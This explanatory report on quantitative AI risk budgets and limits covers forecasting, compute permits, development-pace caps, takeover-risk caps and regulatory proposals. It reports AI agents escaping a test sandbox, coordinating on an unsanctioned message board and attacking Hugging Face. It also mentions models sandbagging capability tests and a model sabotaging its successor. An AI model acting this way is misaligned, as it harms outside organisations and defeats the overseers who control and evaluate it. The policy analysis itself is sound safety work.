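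| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The trial found no significant benefit from AI. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group with AI, compared with 16% from the superforecasters. AI models have improved a great deal since the trial, so it is better evidence of how accurate the forecasters were than of today's risk.

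Experts have also underestimated AI. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The later group, by contrast, expected too much of AI in the laboratory. A risk model that starts from test scores depends on how those scores relate to laboratory performance.

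Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The forecasters' answers were much closer together after they saw the trial results and each other's predictions. Closer agreement doesn't make the answers more accurate, because people can converge on a wrong answer.

### Disasters that haven't happened

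An insurer can test a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that catastrophic AI risks have no such record, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose. After ten years without a particular kind of disaster, we can be 95% confident only that its chance is below about 26% a year. Confirming this way that the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

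Another difficulty is that analysts can model only some of the ways things might go wrong. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. If sound estimates for a few scenarios already exceed the limit, the developer has failed, but estimates below the limit don't show that the developer has passed, because the scenarios nobody modelled could push the total risk above it.

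A developer that wants its estimate to fall under the limit also has a reason to keep its list of scenarios short. SaferAI, in its article *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, suspects that some companies already make private estimates, rely too heavily on a few experts and scenarios, and underestimate the risk because they are in a race. If the estimates are private, outsiders can't challenge them.

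### The argument from unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) apply the point about missing scenarios to five developers' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. In their view, the frameworks make too little allowance for dangers that nobody has listed, tests that miss an ability, or safeguards that fail unnoticed. A company that goes ahead on this basis is assuming that all of those risks are small. They argue that nobody understands AI well enough to be so sure, and that mature industries start from the assumption that "we have probably missed something important".

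A hypothetical example shows how confident a developer might need to be in its tests. Suppose its limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, and the risk it has modelled is well below that. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that its tests missed a dangerous ability, and a 10% chance of disaster that year if they did. That adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be at least 99.9% sure that its tests had missed no such ability, even if the dangers it had modelled carried no risk.

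Collman and colleagues still want companies to publish how much total risk they think they are creating, how reliable their safeguards and tests are, how much risk they will accept, and how they arrived at each figure. They predict that honest figures would be high enough to discourage investors and alarm policymakers, and they think this is partly why companies don't publish them. They consider a disaster on the scale of extinction very likely, but their criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on that.

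The criticism still has force, although Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports that outsiders sometimes review. The weak point of a risk estimate is the probability of harm from something everyone has missed. Nobody can estimate that reliably, and a developer that put it at 0.01% instead of 1% would cut that part of its estimated risk by a factor of 100. An outsider could at least see the figure and ask what justified it.

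### What rough numbers can still do

A rough risk estimate can show what two people disagree about. SaferAI's article describes a typical conversation in which one person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak, while the other puts the chance of a disaster with more than a million deaths at 5% and considers that acceptable. More tests of the AI model can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

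Numerical estimates also make errors easier to find. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays flat, people can find the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. According to SaferAI's article, early risk estimates for nuclear reactors were also poor, but producing them pushed experts to publish their methods and improve them. Estimates for AI may improve more slowly, because the ways an AI system can fail are harder to list than the ways a reactor can.

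Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate of the total risk. Two risk models may give different estimates of how many people an AI system will kill but still show that the same safeguard would save the most lives. Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if they rely on the same experts or underlying AI, much as the SBTi's eight scenarios are less independent than they look.

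An estimate also needs less precision when it is far from the limit. Righetti's central estimate is that the dangerous capabilities would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. If that were a thousand times too high, the correct figure of 12 would still be 1,200 times what the extended HSE line allows. An estimate with that much error would be useless for judging a developer close to its limit, but it is enough to show that such capabilities would need strong safeguards under a limit anywhere near that strict.

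### Incidents as evidence

Some data began to emerge in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian statistics for using evidence like this. The method starts from an expert's estimate and revises it as new observations come in. Suppose one expert put the chance of such a break-in at 1 in 10 a year, another put it at 1 in 1,000, and an outsider found both equally believable. If a break-in then happened within the year, the outsider should favour the first expert by 100 to 1, because the first gave the event 100 times the probability that the second did.

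Turning the incident into a frequency is harder. The 700 agents shared a message board, so they count as closer to one event than to 700. Analysts would also have to know how many similar tests ended without a break-in. If there was one break-in in 1,000 comparable tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. OpenAI has since added monitoring, so the old rate may not apply to its newer tests. Jackson and colleagues warn that incident records are also biased, because developers tend to highlight successes over failures, and that the records often don't show what part AI played.

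The break-in is also evidence about only one stage of a risk model. It shows that agents can escape a test environment and attack another organisation, but not how often such an attack would kill anyone. Checking a model one stage at a time is still useful, and is probably the only way to check it before a catastrophe.

### Compared with carbon

In carbon accounting, the limit is more uncertain than the company's emissions. The manufacturer can calculate its emissions from fuel bills, but the error in estimates of the world's remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C could be larger than the budget itself. An AI developer could have a limit of exactly 1 in 10,000, because people choose it, but its estimate of its own risk could be wrong by a factor of 100.

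Uncertainty in the estimate makes it harder to judge a company than uncertainty in the limit does. When climate scientists revise the carbon budget, the revision applies to everyone, and no single company controls it. With AI, the uncertainty arises again with every new model, and the developer that wants to release the model usually has the best information about it. Climate scientists can also check how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes against a long record of emissions and temperatures that grows every year.

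Companies' emissions counts can be wrong too, but the consequences are usually smaller. The manufacturer's overstated emissions made its 2030 target only about a tenth too loose. In the hospital example, a ninefold error could mean the difference between no safeguards and safeguards that stop 98% of attackers.

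## Could a total risk budget be divided among AI developers?

A limit on each developer's risk doesn't limit the total. If ten developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 1 in 1,000. The total can also grow unnoticed. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which developers compare each new model with the latest ones and the baseline rises with every release. A risk budget would set a limit on the total and divide it among developers, as climate policy does with carbon.

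### Sharing out one limit

Suppose governments decided that the chance of an AI disaster, from all developers together, should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance that all of them avoid a disaster is the product of their individual chances. The total risk is therefore:

*Total risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)*

Here p₁ is one developer's yearly risk, p₂ is another's, and n is the number of developers. When every risk is small, the total is almost exactly their sum, so ten developers can have about 1 in 100,000 each. Adding large risks overstates the total. If ten developers each have a 10% risk, the sum is 100%, but the real total is 65%.

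An eleventh developer would reduce each share to 1 in 110,000, a cut of 9%. If the first ten kept their old shares and the newcomer got the same, the total would be 10% over the limit. If governments held back 30% of the total from the start, they could later give four newcomers the same share as each of the first ten.

The shares don't have to be equal, but some climate rules work badly for AI. Grandfathering would give the largest shares to the developers that are most dangerous now, and a developer that expected the rule would have a reason to look dangerous in the base year. An anonymous web page, Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, suggests smaller budgets for organisations with advanced safety teams and larger ones for early-stage projects. Under the climate version of this idea, rich countries cut faster because they can afford to, but with AI it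 would allow the most risk to the developers least able to control it.

### When the risks aren't separate

Developers use similar methods, so their models may fail for the same reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

If all ten developers used a training method with a hidden flaw, and the flaw had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of making all ten fail at once, each developer's annual risk would be 1 in 100,000 and the sum would be 1 in 10,000. But the ten failures would be one event, so the true chance of any failure would be only 1 in 100,000. Shared causes can therefore make the sum too high, but never too low, as long as each developer's own estimate is right.

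However, the single event would be much larger. If each model's failure killed 60 people, ten failing at once would kill 600. If a limit covered only disasters with 100 or more deaths, assessors who looked at one developer at a time would miss this one, because no developer could cause such a disaster alone.

Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Suppose two developers share the 1 in 10,000 limit equally, and each developer's model on its own uses up its 1 in 20,000 share. If attackers who combine the two models add another 1 in 20,000, the total is 50% over the limit, and an assessor who tests each model separately won't find the excess. The extra risk could count equally against both developers' budgets, or entirely against the budget of whoever released second, which would favour the company that got to market first.

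Competition also links the developers' risks. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates account for the systems competitors are expected to build, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed share of the risk budget would remove that excuse, because a company's allowance would stay the same whatever its rivals did.

### A budget that lasts more than a year

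A yearly limit still allows the risk to add up over time. The hazard, h(t), is the chance per year of a catastrophe at time t, given that none has happened yet. Over a short interval dt, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together over a whole period gives:

*Chance of avoiding catastrophe = exp(−∫h(t) dt)*

The integral adds up the hazard over the period. With a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 1% over a century, 9.5% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000 years.

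If people wanted to keep the total risk below 1% for all time, a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year would use up the budget in about 100 years. For the budget to last indefinitely, the hazard has to fall towards zero. For example, it could start at 1 in 1,000 a year and fall by 10% every year, because those yearly risks never add up to more than 1%. But if the hazard levelled off at 1 in 100,000 a year after 44 years, the rest of the budget would last only about ten more years.

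Emissions have to reach net zero because a lower but constant rate only delays the date when the budget runs out, and the same is true of risk.

Unlike risk, emitted carbon is a physical stock, so scientists can measure the CO2 in the air and compare it with what countries say they emitted. Risk that causes no harm leaves almost nothing to measure. If one developer ran a 1 in 100 risk last year, another ran a 1 in a million risk, and neither had an accident, the outcomes would look the same. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in provide a partial record, but an auditor checking whether a developer had exceeded its risk budget would mostly have to reconstruct how much risk it had taken.

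Risk also differs from emissions because a gamble that went well in 2020 can't hurt anyone now, whereas CO2 emitted in 2020 is still warming the planet. After a decade in which nothing goes wrong, people could reasonably argue that they should have the full 1% again. If they got a fresh 1% every decade, the total risk over a century would be almost 10%. A lifetime budget therefore works only if people commit to it in advance and keep to it after the early years turn out fine.

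Some of the risk that a developer creates does persist. If it releases a model for anyone to download, it can't take the copies back. Suppose the model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster each year for 20 years. The total risk is then 1 in 5,000, and a budget that counted only the first year would miss 95% of it. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that a 12-month limit would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

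### What the proposals would cap

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Several proposals from 2026 would set industry-wide limits. In February, Christoph suggested permits for computing power in a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. In August, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offered several options, from a temporary pause to a cap on risk. In November, Amodei called for laws that include a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. The same month, Banerjee and Raju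 (2026), in *CENTRY*, set out a risk budget, but for a single AI system.

| Proposal | What it limits | Unit | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph's permits | Total compute for high-stakes training runs | Compute × risk multiplier | Developers obtain permits, for example at auction, and can trade them |
| AI Futures Project's compute shares | Compute for making AI more capable | Percentage of a company's compute | Each company can use about 5% of its own |
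| AI Futures Project's age limit | Use of new models in AI research | Months since training ended | The same wait, perhaps 9 months, for every company |
| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Chance of an irreversible AI takeover | Percent per month | The same cap for every company |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of new models to improve the next ones | Days | The same wait for every company |
| CENTRY | Expected harm from one AI system | Whatever measure of harm the user chooses | The system's data, hardware and models each get a share |

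Only Christoph's permits divide a fixed total among developers, and that total is in compute.

### Permits for compute

Compute is an attractive thing to cap because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour. Under Christoph's plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for that compute, and the number required per unit would depend on a risk multiplier informed by independent evaluators. A developer with strong safeguards might need half a permit per unit, and one with weak safeguards two. Random audits and rising penalties would make it cheaper to comply than to cheat.

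Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". The multiplier is supposed to connect the two, but estimating it still requires measuring risk. Trading permits can make mistakes in that estimate worse. Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits, and two equally dangerous developers should both have a multiplier of 1, but evaluators mistakenly give one 0.5 and the other 1.5.

| | Underrated developer's compute | Overrated developer's compute | Total |
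|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multipliers, 50 permits each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong multipliers, 50 permits each, no trading | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| Wrong multipliers, underrated developer buys every permit | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The developer whose risk was underestimated can outbid its rival because each permit lets it train with three times as much compute. Permits therefore tend to go to the developers whose risk the evaluators have underestimated most. A badly calibrated meter would cause the same problem in a carbon market, but an inspector could test the meter.

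Another weakness of a compute cap is that better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, whereas a tonne of CO2 causes about as much warming whoever emits it. If efficiency doubled every year, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year to hold capabilities at the same level. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concludes that compute thresholds are at best a first filter, because small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless.

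Permits would also push developers to find methods that need less computation. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a cap on AI computation to save energy and help smaller companies compete, rather than to improve safety. They want scarcity to make developers more efficient, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found more efficient methods after the US restricted its access to chips. That result is useful if the cap is meant to save electricity, but a cap meant for safety would be encouraging developers to find ways around it.

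Christoph acknowledges that developers could also split a large training run into pieces that each stay below the high-stakes threshold. Training permits would not cover the compute that developers use to run their models. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses about 10²⁷ operations a year to answer prompts, roughly what it takes to train a leading model. Attackers do harm by using a model, yet two developers could need the same number of permits even if one had a hundred times as many users.

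The permits could still slow the whole industry down, and Christoph presents them as one layer of regulation among several. He points out that the EU's carbon market also started badly, with regulators issuing too many permits and the price crashing. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. EU regulators could detect the surplus by comparing permits with measured emissions. A compute regulator could measure how much compute developers had used, but not how much risk the cap had prevented.

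### Limits on the pace of development

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Regulators would start with a lower share for safety, perhaps 5%, and raise it once the rules worked.

Safety research is hard to tell from other research, so auditors would mainly check that companies published the results and most of the code. A company that used compute meant for safety research to make its models more capable would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make the safety research less relevant.

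The shares work like an emissions intensity target, because they limit a percentage rather than a total. At 5%, a company with 1,000 units of compute can use 50 to improve its models, and one with 100 units can use 5. If both double their compute, the total rises from 55 to 110. The larger company also keeps its tenfold advantage, much as it would under grandfathering. AI Futures Project would deal with growth by measuring the models' capabilities and adjusting the shares.

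A company could try to evade the rule by having a customer generate training data and then buying it. AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. A company might also train its models to do badly on the capability tests. Auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on the test tasks and checking whether its score jumps.

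Age limits and waiting periods are easier to check because they are measured in days. In late November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve the next one, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If a new model normally took four months and no other work could fill the gap, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. If automation cut the cycle to one month, the same waits would lengthen it by 47% and 300%. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, which is when people have the least time to notice problems. But it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't make a dangerous model safer unless someone uses the time to fix it.

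IFP, a US think tank, proposes a conditional slowdown, with thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and incentives for companies to move resources elsewhere once they pass one.

### A monthly cap on risk

AI Futures Project considers a cap on assessed risk the best option in principle. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible AI takeover in a coming period. The government would combine their estimates into a weighted average and compare it with a limit.

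The group gives illustrative numbers. At full speed, it might take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, this works out at an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

The formula for total risk shows what this cap would and wouldn't limit, if the monthly risks are independent.

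| Companies at 1% a month | Duration | Total chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 42% |
| 4 | 18 months | 52% |
| 3 | 30 months | 60% |

A fixed monthly cap limits how much risk each company takes per month, but it doesn't set a total budget, because the total rises with each new company and each extra month. If companies slowed down but kept taking 1% risk a month, the total would increase because they would be taking it for longer. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, each of the three companies would have to average less than 0.6% a month. A regulator who wanted to limit the total would have to tighten the cap whenever the period got longer or another company joined.

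AI Futures Project calls its own 40% figure "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour. The figure estimates what the US could achieve alone, not how much risk people should accept. This makes it closer to UNEP's best remaining route, which exceeds 1.5°C, than to the 1.5°C limit itself. The group would also tighten the cap if China regulated its developers and relax it if China sped up.

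A risk cap's main advantage is that it rewards anything that reduces risk. A company could get more room under the cap by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor, whereas a compute share would reward neither. Fixed compute shares also provide most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, but AI Futures Project thinks that time is most valuable later.

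But a risk cap is easier to manipulate than a limit on compute use. Companies would press assessors to lower their estimates, and a government could use a vague risk assessment to punish a company it disliked. A company would find it much harder to hide that it had used 20% of its compute for something when the limit is 5%. Companies might also neglect research that takes years to produce results, because a risk cap rewards them for keeping risk low in the near term.

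### A budget inside one system

CENTRY comes closest to a risk budget in the literal sense, but it divides the budget among the parts of one AI system instead of among developers. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, which means multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They then split the risk (R) and the budget (B) into data (D), hardware (H) and models (M):

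*R(D) + R(H) + R(M) ≤ B(D) + B(H) + B(M)*

Suppose a system's budget is six expected deaths a year, with two each for its data, hardware and models. If the data accounts for three, the hardware for one and the models for two, the system meets the total but the data exceeds its share. Banerjee and Raju want every part to stay within its own limit, so this system would need correcting. If the parts were companies, a permit market would let one company's unused share cover another's excess.

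Expected harm is useful for a shared budget because it can be added up even when the risks have a common cause. In the example of the hidden flaw, ten models that would each kill 60 people contribute the same expected deaths whether they fail together or separately. The disadvantage, as with the chemical works, is that it treats many small accidents the same as one huge one. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that is stricter about large accidents. It allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident with 10 deaths, but only 1 in a billion for one with 1,000, so an accident that kills 100 times as many people has to be 10,000 times less likely.

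Because CENTRY can't measure the three risks directly, it monitors an AI system's inputs and behavior, predicts the next interaction, and treats wrong predictions as possible evidence that one of the parts has become riskier. It can then restrict the data, hardware or models the system uses. Banerjee and Raju prove that this can keep a system within its budget under stated conditions, one of which is that CENTRY's risk ratings are well calibrated. People still have to decide how to measure harm and how large the budgets should be. The method could help a company notice that a system is becoming more dangerous, but it couldn't help a regulator decide how much risk to allow that company.

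### Developers outside the scheme

A single company outside the scheme can exceed the whole budget. If the limit is a total risk of 1 in 10,000, ten developers can each run a risk of 1 in 100,000. If an eleventh refuses to join and runs a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total is about 11 times the limit. The eleventh developer's risk alone would be ten times the limit, even if the other ten shut down. Carbon budgets also work less well when companies stay out, but no single company emits enough to exceed the world's yearly allowance by itself.

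Strict rules can also push companies abroad. Carbon markets often give companies free permits to discourage this, according to Bornstein and Bedi. Free permits would make staying cheaper, but an AI developer might still leave if it wanted to train a larger model than its permits allowed.

AI Futures Project thinks the US could slow down alone for a while. It puts the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. US companies are also poorly protected against theft by other governments, so if they race ahead, China could steal the most dangerous models soon after they are built.

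An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, but inspectors would have to find undeclared data centres ("dark compute"). The agreement would also leave countries with large amounts of computing power that they weren't using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could start using all of it for that at once, and AI might then advance very quickly.

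## Who could set the limit and judge AI commitments against it?

Someone has to choose the limit, whether it applies to one developer or to all of them together. In climate policy, several bodies share the work of setting the limit and judging commitments against it, but AI developers still do most of this work themselves.

| Role | Climate | AI, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | IPCC, with yearly updates from other researchers | International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel |
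| Choose the limit | Governments, in the Paris Agreement | Each developer |
| Turn the limit into a minimum for each company | SBTi | Each developer, though researchers have proposed common methods |
| Check commitments against the minimum | Validator | Mostly the developer, with some outside reviews; in the EU, the European Commission can intervene |

A weakened standard is easier to notice when one body sets the limit and another judges commitments against it. The SBTi can revise its own rules, but outsiders can still compare the new rules with a carbon budget that the SBTi doesn't control. When an AI developer loosens a threshold, outsiders have no fixed number to compare it with.

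### Scientists with no limit to convert

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts worked on the February 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations and doesn't include a risk budget or a judgement of how much risk the world should accept.

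The IPCC publishes carbon budgets for several temperature limits and leaves the choice of limit to governments. An AI equivalent would be a table of the safeguards that would keep the yearly chance of a major attack below 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on. Nobody can fill in that table reliably yet.

The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This shows governments the direction of change, but not how much stronger the safeguards need to be. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

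### What came of the promises in Seoul

Governments and companies made promises about risk thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable", with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they had chosen it. They would not develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that point. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether their frameworks are adequate, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

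In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. China did not join the agreement, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the companies' commitments.

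A threshold for severe risk shows when a model needs safeguards. The companies' thresholds for intolerable risk also had to limit how much risk could remain after safeguards. Governments therefore took on the easier task and left companies to decide how much risk was acceptable, the kind of decision governments had made for the climate in Paris.

The ministers' plan did not produce shared thresholds. At the Paris summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together to discuss them, but the OECD's account ends with open questions about how to measure thresholds, build consensus on them and respond when a model crosses one. Almost a year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published an authoritative, universally accepted set. Jackson and colleagues mention the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose signatories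 from around the world want clear and verifiable thresholds. The campaign can pressure governments but can't set a limit for them.

The companies did more. Four others joined the original 16, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and most of the 20 published frameworks. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20, including all three from China, had not published one, though they had promised to.

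Many of the published frameworks were also weaker than the Seoul text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies on whether they would halt development if their safeguards fell short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

### A minimum that every developer shares

Researchers have started on the job that the SBTi does for the climate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which would leave developers free to set stricter thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would estimate expected harm as in the hospital example, then adjust it for how the developer releases the model:

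*Added harm = exposure factor × added harm if the public can use the model online*

The exposure factor is 1 for public online access. It is lower if only approved customers can use the model, and can be higher if anyone can download it, because users can then remove the safeguards. Suppose a model with public access would add $2 billion a year in cyber damage, and the common limit is $1 billion. The exposure factors are also invented.

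| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved customers | 0.3 | $0.6 billion | Nothing more |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $2 billion | Halve the harm |
| Anyone, by download | 3 | $6 billion | Cut the harm by 83% |

A single limit can therefore require different safeguards for the same model. It would also let an outsider compare companies. Currently, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do, so the same model could cross one threshold but not the other.

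The method is not ready for a regulator to use. Anterola and colleagues find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a minimum, and they call their cyberattack inputs illustrative. They cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could detect an extra $1 billion in totals that uncertain, so an auditor would have to check the model's inputs instead.

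They also need a source for the limit. One benchmark they use comes from state laws in California and New York, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They acknowledge that California's figure applies to a single incident, while their estimates of cyber damage are annual totals. Like xAI's figure of 100 deaths, the definition leaves out probability. The SBTi could start from a temperature limit that governments had already agreed on, but anyone trying to do the same job for AI also has to choose the acceptable risk.

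### Can the European Commission reject lax criteria?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks, such as those to public health and safety. These developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

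Under Commitment 4 of the code (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether a model meets them, and decide whether to go ahead. Measure 4.1 covers how developers set and justify those criteria. The code doesn't set a maximum risk that applies to every developer.

It does have two protections against lax criteria. One is a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers must include it in case a test misses an ability or someone gets around the model's safeguards. But the margin is measured from the level of risk the developer chooses to accept. With a tenfold margin, a developer that accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 has to stop at 1 in 10,000, while one that accepts 1 in 100 can go up to 1 in 1,000.

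The other safeguard is a comparison with the rest of the field. According to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the code's safety chapter, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. This makes it harder for one company to fall behind, but it sets a weak standard if every developer's methods are weak.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, it can request stronger safeguards if it evaluates a model and has "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A panel of independent experts can alert it to systemic risks under *Article 90*.

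Article 93 doesn't mention acceptance criteria, so it gives the Commission no explicit power to reject a developer's criteria as too lax. The Commission can still find that a model is too risky even though it meets those criteria. It could probably also argue that a developer with very lax criteria had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

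The Commission would have to build each case around a particular model, and the standard of "serious and substantiated concern" gives developers no number to design for in advance. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, according to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu. If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding. Europe's first real limits on AI risk might therefore come from negotiations with individual companies rather than a public decision about how much risk is acceptable.

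### What a US regulator would have to find

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had been confidentially circulating its own draft bill in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the draft's contents.

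| Proposal | Main powers | Test of whether a model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models | The regulator's judgement of danger, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approve advanced models before release | Whatever the regulator requires for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models, place government evaluators inside companies, limit how fast capabilities grow | The regulator's judgement of danger; developers are also liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
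| Anthropic's draft | Ask a court to block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk, which the government has to prove |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would make a careless developer pay for harm, giving the developer a reason to be careful even where the regulator has set no standard. But the rule would work poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Most of the Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

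Anthropic's test would be very hard for a regulator to meet. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100 or more people, its risk would be ten times the 1 in 10,000 limit used in earlier examples. But a court might not call a disaster imminent if it would happen about once in a thousand years. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. An advantage of Anthropic's test is that it would make it difficult for a government to use safety as a pretext for blocking a company's model for political reasons.

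The proposals also differ in who has the burden of proof, which could matter more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the best estimate of a model's risk is 1 in 20,000, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The true figure might then be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 million. The developer can't release the model if it has to prove that the risk is below the limit, but the government can't stop the release if it has to prove that the risk is above the limit. Making the limit ten times stricter or looser wouldn't change either result. Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government, while a rule that requires approval before release would normally put it on the developer.

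### Who decides in other industries

Public agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. This is the main finding of Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison from the International Center for Future Generations.

A nuclear operator needs a licence to build, run or close a plant. In the US and France, the regulator sets numerical limits, and France's limit on reactor failures is stricter than the US one. Britain's regulator puts less weight on numbers and judges each plant's safety case separately. International standards leave most of these details to each country, so governments could regulate without first agreeing on one worldwide figure.

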